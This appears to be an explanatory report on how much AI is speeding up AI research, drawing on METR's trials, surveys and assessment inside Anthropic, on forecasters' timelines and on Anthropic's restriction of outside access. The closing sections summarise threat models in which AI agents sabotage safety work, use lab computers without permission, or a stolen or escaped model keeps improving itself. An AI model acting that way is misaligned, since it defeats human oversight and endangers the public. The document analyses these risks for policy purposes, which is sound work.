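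Models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Those experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final entries and in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. They found no component that wasn't already in the research literature. The best entries combined or adapted known methods. But the human experts didn't invent anything either, so the test can't show whether people are better at inventing methods. It shows only that 40 hours of work on one chip didn't require inventing one.

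### Timing developers with and without AI

The most direct way to measure how much faster people work with AI is a randomised trial, since a test on set tasks can't show this. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of their tasks, whether they could use AI. AI made the developers 19% slower, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work.

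The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, since it concerns a few developers using models that are almost two years old. But those developers also believed AI was saving them time, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points. Newer models may be more useful, but people may still be just as bad at judging how much AI helps them.

METR ran a second trial later in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but the method can no longer reliably show by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so its raw estimate of the speedup was probably too low.

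Developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once. If a developer starts three agents on three tasks and all of them finish after two hours, timing each task separately gives two hours per task and misses that the developer finished three in that time. Such trials are also becoming more expensive, because someone has to do the comparison tasks without AI, and those tasks take longer as AI users attempt more ambitious work.

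### Asking people instead

Because trials had run into problems, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about how much AI had changed their work. The survey distinguished speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, from value, meaning how much more useful the person's work has become overall. A researcher who uses AI to make an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week has gained a lot of speed, but may have gained little value if the project didn't need the chart.

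The median answer for speed was a threefold gain. METR asked about value in three ways and got median gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. One version asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. METR considers value closer to what matters for AI progress, and by that standard the answers about speed greatly overstate the gain.

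Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who use AI most may have been the most likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

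The survey's median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 a year later. Respondents estimated the March 2025 figure from memory, and METR's trial measured a slowdown in roughly the same period. The survey respondents and trial participants did different work, but the contrast is a reason to treat remembered gains with caution.

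### The disputed fourfold gain

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic finds it plausible that many of its technical staff produce several times as much, but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

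Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold gain is very unlikely if it means researcher uplift, which covers meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. The author guessed, with low confidence, that uplift was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for engineering work alone, and thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the matter in detail would put researcher uplift closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

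The dispute is partly about what "productivity" means. A researcher might truthfully say that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, even though without AI they would have skipped some of it and done something more important. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answered in this way, which would mean their answers measure speed. In METR's own survey, a wider group reported a threefold gain in speed, not far from Anthropic's figure.

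The answer affects how close Anthropic was to its own safety threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. By Redwood Research's formula, an uplift of 4 makes research about 2.15 times as fast. About a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which this uplift doesn't speed up, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. An uplift of about 5.3 would double the pace. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift was 4, Anthropic's estimate comes to about 40, which Redwood Research thinks is far too high.

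Anthropic's estimate would make more sense if extra labour were a very poor substitute for scarce computing power, or if the poll greatly overstated uplift. Redwood Research asked the company to publish its reasoning, the exact survey question and how long respondents had spent answering it. Anthropic has since said that the question was about projects people would have been working on anyway. This removes some of the ambiguity but doesn't correct for respondents' optimism.

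Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 is also a guess rather than a measurement. An outsider made it about a model that the public couldn't use, and Anthropic's models have improved since. The poll is weak evidence that uplift was as high as 4, but the critique doesn't show that it was below 2.

### Judgement and the work of a whole laboratory

It is much harder to measure whether AI can choose a good research direction. Success may take months to appear, and nobody finds out how a different direction would have turned out.

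Anthropic repeated its test of how well models suggest the next step in research, this time using 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. Claude models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. When the researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview's suggestions were better 64% of the time. The models seem useful for noticing a poor direction but seldom improve on a good one. Neither figure measures who would do better over a whole project, because each test covers a single step.

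In its November update, METR gave models a more open-ended task, designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR designs evaluations itself, so its staff are well placed to judge the models' designs, but their judgments are still opinions.

Experts often disagree about research ideas, which makes a reliable test hard to build. Anthropic created one called TASTE, unrelated to TasteVal, from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that Claude had written. Experienced researchers chose the better proposal in each pair. Their first ratings agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so Anthropic had them discuss their scores and kept the ratings they felt sure of. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher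 would agree with the final choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time at its highest effort setting. This suggests that the model's preferences differ from the experts', but nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research.

OpenAI's records of how its researchers use AI show the same division of work. According to 龙's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news report on the company's September figures, deciding what to do and whether to continue made up only a small part of the agents' output. Most of the growth was in writing code, giving technical help and monitoring runs. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. This figure measures running time, so a day an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as a day it spends finding a better training method.

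Researchers at OpenAI were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI had acquired much more computing power since then, so the company doesn't attribute the whole increase to AI agents. Evidence from individual researchers can't separate those causes. It also doesn't show the delays caused by everyone speeding up at once. At Anthropic, for example, engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. To find out whether a whole laboratory is moving faster, METR had to look at confidential evidence from inside Anthropic, and much of it was ambiguous.

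## Whether whole laboratories are progressing faster

A laboratory's pace can be measured by how much its models improve each year. If they improve twice as much in a year as they used to, the laboratory is moving twice as fast, whatever its staff believe about their own productivity. This measurement needs a scale that covers several years of models, which no single benchmark provides, because a test that was hard for the models of 2024 is now too easy to distinguish between the best current models.

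### One score from many benchmarks

Researchers get round this with item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how the group used it to build an index of mathematical ability. Every model has an ability and every question has a difficulty, and the method assumes that:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

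Here a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and another to 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Two models can share a scale without taking the same tests, as long as results from other models link those tests.

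The Epoch Capabilities Index treats whole benchmarks in much the same way. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. A point means little by itself, so researchers look for acceleration by comparing how fast scores rise in different periods. If a company's best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, its progress is 1.9 times as fast. Doubling every score would double both rates and leave the ratio unchanged.

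Other changes to the scale do affect the ratio. The method relies on an assumption about how test difficulties are spread out. A different assumption can stretch the top of the scale, where the newest models are, more than the bottom, which makes the same test results look like faster progress. The scale is also less precise once models have nearly mastered a benchmark. In the formula above, a model four units above a question's difficulty answers correctly 98% of the time and a model five units above it 99%, so a large gain in ability barely changes the score.

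In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the older results, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Two straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones.

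The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Progress on it hadn't sped up, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models by trial and error.

This acceleration began in 2024, before AI wrote more than a few per cent of Anthropic's code. A new way of training models explains it better than AI assistance does. An index can therefore rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research.

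### More chips, or training for the test

A developer that trains a model with far more computing power will usually get a better model even if its research is no better. Laboratories have been adding chips for years, so the earlier rate of improvement already reflects ordinary growth in computing power. Computing power can raise that rate only if its growth speeds up or a developer uses an unusual amount of it on one model.

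Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, may owe its jump in index score to its size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If size explains the jump, progress could slow again once computing power returns to its usual trend.

Developers can also get a temporary burst of progress by moving computing power to a neglected stage of training. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed the change to reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error. Developers had spent little on that stage and could increase spending on it very quickly, but only until it became a sizeable share of their total. The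 analysis therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

Developers can also raise scores by training models on material that resembles the tests. Anthropic calculates a version of the index from its own test results, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the company may tune its models more heavily for those tests, which would make its scores higher than those Epoch AI measures independently. A model tuned this way would score higher on the index without becoming much better at anything else, including AI research.

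### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outsider who sees only released models can't tell which explanation is right. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at a level equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the assessment. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

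The data included scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to those models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

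METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed, but not everyone. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and the estimate depends a good deal on how METR analysed that data. The last column below applies METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the increase, so a pace of 1.9 becomes 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.

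| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before | Pace with only the part due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.8 |
| Values that wouldn't surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 1.2 to 2.6 |

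The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from different assumptions about the spread of difficulty, most of which fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic has hardly sped up.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including the others distorts the comparison. The second possibility is the reverse of the suspicion about Mythos Preview, and the public figures aren't enough to tell which is correct.

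METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. That alone doesn't rule out a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning, but METR also had data on how much compute each kind of training used, so it could have noticed such a shift.

The unreleased models are evidence against the other explanation, that Anthropic's progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone could argue this from the public models alone, but that doing so is much harder once the newer internal models are included, because they continue along the steeper line. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could still exaggerate the change in pace, and the company's models have nearly mastered a growing share of the benchmarks in the index.

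### How much of the increase is due to AI

The index measures how fast the models improve but doesn't identify the cause. METR thinks that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. Its estimate of about 80% is subjective, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

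The interviews support more than one explanation for the speed-up. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now try many more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this might change.

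If the 80% is about right, AI must be making researchers far more productive than the doubling suggests. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but was not part of this project and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through larger training runs. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of the progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must now improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double. If they provided half, the factor is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
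2. In a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives labour and compute equal weight, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up in algorithms, which gives an uplift of between 4 and 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the uplift is therefore about 10.

Greenblatt's simpler formula gave an uplift of only 3.5 for a doubling, because it left out the contribution of training runs and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, an even higher figure than Cotra's. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Staff have good reason to believe they are much faster, but people in earlier studies overestimated their own gains, and a quick vote is unlikely to correct for that.

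The result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's assessment, estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one.

### The evidence the public can't see

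Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could list the missing evidence in general terms, including key measurements from inside the training process, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

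These redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Anyone can inspect the published index estimate of 1.9, but by itself it is fairly weak support for a doubling, since other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's greater confidence comes partly from redacted evidence. Its attribution of the speedup to AI depends even more on such evidence. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for that judgement are redacted too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports a finding of no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind it is redacted.

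Seeing the hidden evidence wouldn't remove all doubt. METR says much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to interpret it.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the details could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said the details were also commercially sensitive. Anthropic gives much the same safety reason for limiting what Fable 5 will do for outsiders, and its motive there may also be partly commercial.

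METR also had reasons to be careful with Anthropic, since it needs companies to keep letting it in and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. During METR's visit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. These circumstances gave Anthropic mixed incentives, because investors may welcome a company that is speeding up but regulators may want to restrain it.

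### Anthropic's changing estimates

Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In February it argued that the risk from automated research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how staff used its models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to do all of it.

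In August, Brinsa reports, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was making its research much faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed. A confidential version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR used numbers in that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

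Later system cards gave somewhat lower numbers. Mowshowitz reports an estimate of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model, the smallest in Anthropic's range. Adding a few newer internal models raised the second figure to METR's 1.9, so the next few could change it again. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, because the 1.7 and 1.9 figures compare slopes on the index and so include the effects of causes other than AI.

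### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) covers an October report in which Google DeepMind said its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind put this down to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

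The two companies may be in different positions. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Gemini 4, guessed that Google DeepMind was getting much less speed-up than its rivals because its models were worse at coding and at working as agents, though its staff might have been using Anthropic's models instead.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November) reports on an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He could be right even if the index rose steadily, since progress might have slowed without AI as good ideas became harder to find. The company may also have sped up since October. But his remark doesn't measure AI's effect, so it is weaker evidence than the index results.

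OpenAI's published figures are mostly about how much its researchers use AI. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites the company's September post, in which the 10% of researchers with the heaviest use went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Researchers wouldn't run so many agents if they found them useless. But spending is an input to research and can rise sevenfold because people try AI on less valuable tasks, so it doesn't show how fast OpenAI's models are improving.

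METR's result therefore applies to one company and doesn't show that every laboratory has doubled its pace. Growth across the industry can also accelerate when no individual company's growth does. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total grew. A chart of the best models could likewise bend upwards if the fastest-improving company takes the lead.

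### What forecasters did with the result

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

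They now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several methods led them there:

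| Method | Superhuman AI researcher expected |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in researcher uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
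| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |

The methods agree more closely than independent evidence would, because nearly all of them use figures from Anthropic. Two start from reports by its staff and its records of AI use. The last method's result depends directly on the figure of 1.7, which the forecasters calculated from METR's estimates. If the part due to AI is 1.2, which is within the range that wouldn't surprise METR, that method would give a later date.

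Selecting runs from the full model can also distort the forecast. The model had given a 1.7-fold acceleration a very low probability, so the runs that match it have unusual settings, which then drive the forecast. When the forecasters also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the expected date moved later. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

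Forecasts like these have changed a lot in a short time. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an easier milestone, AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later revisions also brought dates forward, which suggests that the earlier forecasts were too cautious but doesn't make the new dates precise.

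Even if AI soon does all of AI research, the pace might not keep rising afterwards. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's assessment as strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. A doubling that came mainly from more labour would contradict the strongest claims that scarce computing power limits progress. For example, the formula with an elasticity of 0.4 allowed labour to speed up research by at most about 1.59 times. METR's main estimates imply 1.7, though the lower estimates in its range fit under the limit. Davidson also thinks that a shortage of compute could slow progress later, or that many better algorithms may work only in ever larger training runs.

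Another doubt about the index is that most benchmarks use tasks with definite answers, and METR says the link between its result and broader real-world ability is uncertain. Patel argues that this matters less for AI research than for other fields, because laboratories mainly care whether a new method makes training more efficient or models smarter, which they can test. AI has already solved many well-defined problems in mathematics by persistently combining known ideas, and the same approach may work for much of AI research.

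But testing a training method can take much longer than checking a proof, especially if it needs a large training run, and faster coding does little to shorten the wait. Models that keep improving on benchmarks could therefore still be slow to produce better training methods. The forecasts that extend today's trends in a straight line leave out both this delay and any further speed-up from better AI researchers.

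## The argument that outside access adds to the danger

Even if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, outsiders who use its models may add little to the danger. The case for restricting them has five premises, which Anthropic's documents state or imply:

1. Anthropic's strongest public model speeds up the development of frontier models.
2. Without a restriction, some outsiders would use it for that.
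3. They would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and some would have weaker safeguards than Anthropic.
4. Governments, safety researchers and everyone else would then have less time to prepare.
5. A restriction prevents enough of this to matter.

The argument needs all five. The last one fails if rivals can get nearly the same help elsewhere.

### Anthropic's reasoning in February

When Anthropic introduced the restriction in June, it explained the reason in one paragraph of its system card and referred readers to Section 6.1 of its *Risk Report* (2026), published that February. The *Risk Report* rates the danger from Anthropic's own models as low or very low in four categories. Section 6.1, which is just over a page long, adds the caveat that even if Anthropic keeps its own models safe, it may be helping other developers build equally dangerous ones without equally good precautions.

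Anthropic lists three ways this could happen. Other developers could distil Claude. They could also learn from leaked secrets or study Claude to work out how Anthropic improved it. Finally, Anthropic's success could speed up the whole industry by showing investors that AI makes money and giving suppliers a reason to build more computing capacity.

The June restriction deals with a route that Section 6.1 doesn't list, a rival asking Claude to write its training software, although the underlying worry is the same. A separate classifier deals with distillation. Neither measure affects investment, which could easily matter more. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), a Chinese business report, puts Anthropic's preliminary revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at more than $11.5 billion, compared with $787 million a year earlier. Growth like that gives investors a strong reason to fund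 Anthropic's competitors, whatever Claude refuses to help them with.

Anthropic also says in Section 6.1 that it "isn't obvious" that faster AI development is harmful on balance, and a footnote gives three reasons on each side. The reasons for thinking it harmful are that it leaves less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, gives developers fewer chances to improve their safeguards through experience, and gives the rest of the world less time to understand, adapt to and regulate AI.

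On the other hand, acceleration might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It might also make developers more likely to build very advanced AI with training methods similar to today's, which Anthropic thinks mostly avoid the kind of training most likely to produce dangerous goals. Very advanced AI might also arrive while chips are still fairly scarce. If chips were plentiful when it arrived, developers could immediately run it on an enormous scale, and progress could speed up even more sharply.

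Some of these reasons depend on who is speeding up. Keeping democracies in the lead, for example, is a reason to help American developers and withhold help from Chinese ones, but the June restriction applies to everyone who uses Fable 5.

In June Anthropic was still uncertain how severe the danger was. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a somewhat firmer statement from *When AI builds itself*, that it "would likely be a good thing" to slow development and gain time, if this could be done effectively. That condition matters because one company's restriction slows its rivals only if they have no alternative nearly as good.

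### What outsiders would get, and whether they would use it

A rival with unrestricted access to Fable 5 would not get everything that speeds up Anthropic. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appears to be stronger than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company didn't intend to release it.

CoBench is a set of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and development. Model 2 scored 62.8% on it, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. The rival would therefore be working with a weaker model than Anthropic's own staff use, on code and machines that the model may suit less well. The rival would probably still speed up, but there is no reason to assume it would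 double its pace.

The models that rivals build next are also a greater concern than today's models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low.

The premise that outsiders would use Claude for frontier development is easier to accept. In February Anthropic already expected some other frontier developers to use Claude Opus 4.6. Some outsiders are also willing to break Anthropic's rules. Anthropic identified nearly 200 million exchanges as distillation in its September threat report, according to *The attacks on Claude, caught and disclosed in daylight* (Linford, 2026).

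However, distillation uses Claude's answers as training material, while the restriction blocks engineering help, such as repairing a training cluster. The 200 million exchanges show strong demand for Claude's abilities, but they don't show how many developers would use it as an engineer.

Anthropic also argues that relying only on its contractual ban on building competing models would give developers who ignore the ban an advantage over those who respect it. Classifiers are meant to deny help to "the actors most willing to violate these terms". This would be especially useful if developers who break contracts also tend to neglect safety, which is plausible, but Anthropic gives no evidence for it.

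### The gain over the best substitute

Restricting a model removes only the difference between that model and the best one a developer can still use. That may be another company's model, an open model or the older Claude model that answers in Fable 5's place. People usually measure AI's contribution by comparing it with having no AI. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), for example, defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it. That is a reasonable way to describe an attack that has already happened, but it overstates the effect of a restriction, because developers who lose one model still have others.

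Suppose that a rival would progress 1.5 times as fast with the restricted model as with no AI, and 1.35 times as fast with the best substitute. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works for six months of access, or about 182 days:

1. With the restricted model, the rival makes as much progress as it would have made in 273 days without AI (182 × 1.5).
2. With the substitute, it makes 246 days' worth (182 × 1.35).
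3. The difference is about 27 days of progress at the unassisted pace. A rival using the substitute covers that in about 20 days (27 ÷ 1.35).

Six months of access therefore puts the rival about 20 days ahead of where it would otherwise be. As a formula:

days gained = days of access × (pace with the restricted model ÷ pace with the substitute − 1)

The answer depends heavily on how good the substitute is:

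| Pace with the best substitute | Days gained from six months with the restricted model |
|---|---|
| 1 (no AI at all) | 91 |
| 1.2 | 46 |
| 1.35 | 20 |
| 1.45 | 6 |
| 1.5 (equally good) | 0 |

In the 1.35 case, comparing the restricted model with no AI would make the restriction look more than four times as effective as it is. The lower rows may be more accurate for coding, since 吕 reports that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model released in August, came close to Fable 5 in coding and agent work.

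The restriction also covers only part of a rival's work. If half of the advantage over the substitute came from tasks that Anthropic doesn't block, the rival's pace under the restriction would be about 1.43, and the restriction would delay the rival by about 10 days instead of 20.

Small delays could add up. At the same two speeds, two years of access would be worth about 81 days. A rival that finishes a better model sooner can also use it to build the next one, so the lead could grow. But the gap between the restricted model and its substitutes would have to last the whole two years.

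The gain also differs between developers. A company with an equally strong model gains almost nothing from Claude. A small company with poor alternatives might gain a lot, but it usually lacks the computing power to train a dangerous model. The restriction therefore matters most for developers with plenty of chips and a noticeably weaker model. There may be few of these, but they could include some that Anthropic has good reason to worry about.

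If each company's restriction is judged separately, every leading developer could correctly say that its own model adds little because customers can use someone else's, and none would restrict anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* separates the marginal risk of its systems, meaning the risk they add to that from other developers' systems, from the absolute risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If all the leading developers restricted help with frontier development, the best substitute would be an open or older model. In the example, if the substitute's pace fell from 1.35 to 1.2, the delay would rise from 20 days to 46. A restriction by Anthropic alone is therefore a weaker safety measure than the same restriction across the industry, though it could be a way to start an industry-wide restriction.

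### Weaker safeguards

Anthropic says only that other developers would not "necessarily" have safeguards as good as its own. It doesn't name any developers or compare their precautions. At least one developer somewhere very likely has weaker safeguards, but the argument holds only if this is true of developers who could build dangerous models and would gain substantially from Claude.

A written safety policy is not enough to tell which developers are careful, because safeguards can fail unnoticed. 吕 reports one such failure at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 outside contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with Anthropic's models while an internal setting had accidentally turned off the classifier that blocks dangerous biological information. The setting also turned off record-keeping, so normal monitoring missed the fault for almost a year. A later review found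 no misuse. Anthropic found and disclosed the problem, but a less careful developer might not have.

Unsafe use inside a laboratory may also be more dangerous than use by customers. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers a catastrophe caused by a model's own misaligned behaviour less likely to come from external use than from internal use. Public release does add a possible route to harm, because a misaligned Claude could undermine research at another AI developer that uses it. Anthropic mentions this in the June system card and rates the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as very low.

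### Why less time could be dangerous

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how faster AI research could lead to harm. It came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. It describes two dangers from AI that can rapidly improve AI.

One danger is adaptation lag, in which safety measures and laws fall behind what AI can do. Clymer and colleagues argue that how well society can protect itself depends on the time between a frontier laboratory telling the government about a dangerous capability and irresponsible people obtaining it. Suppose a less careful developer would normally get there six months after the leader. If access to Claude gets it there 20 days sooner, the warning time falls from about 182 days to 162. Governments could probably do much the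 same in either period, unless they were already close to having a defence ready.

The other danger is proliferation, the spread of capabilities to more people and organisations. Developers will find it harder to agree on safety practices as more of them reach the frontier. Proliferation would be especially serious if a stolen or escaped model could keep improving itself, because the model might become far more dangerous months later.

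Clymer and colleagues connect this danger to a demanding threshold. To cross it, AI agents would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give and less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. Capabilities count as catastrophic if they are enough to disrupt key government institutions or cause destruction on the scale of tens of millions of deaths. Clymer and colleagues call their accounts of how this could happen speculative, and say that AI may never cross the threshold.

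A lower threshold concerns oversight inside the laboratory. A developer reaches it when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. At that point, people may no longer understand how their own models are being trained, and agents may sabotage safety work or use the company's computers without permission.

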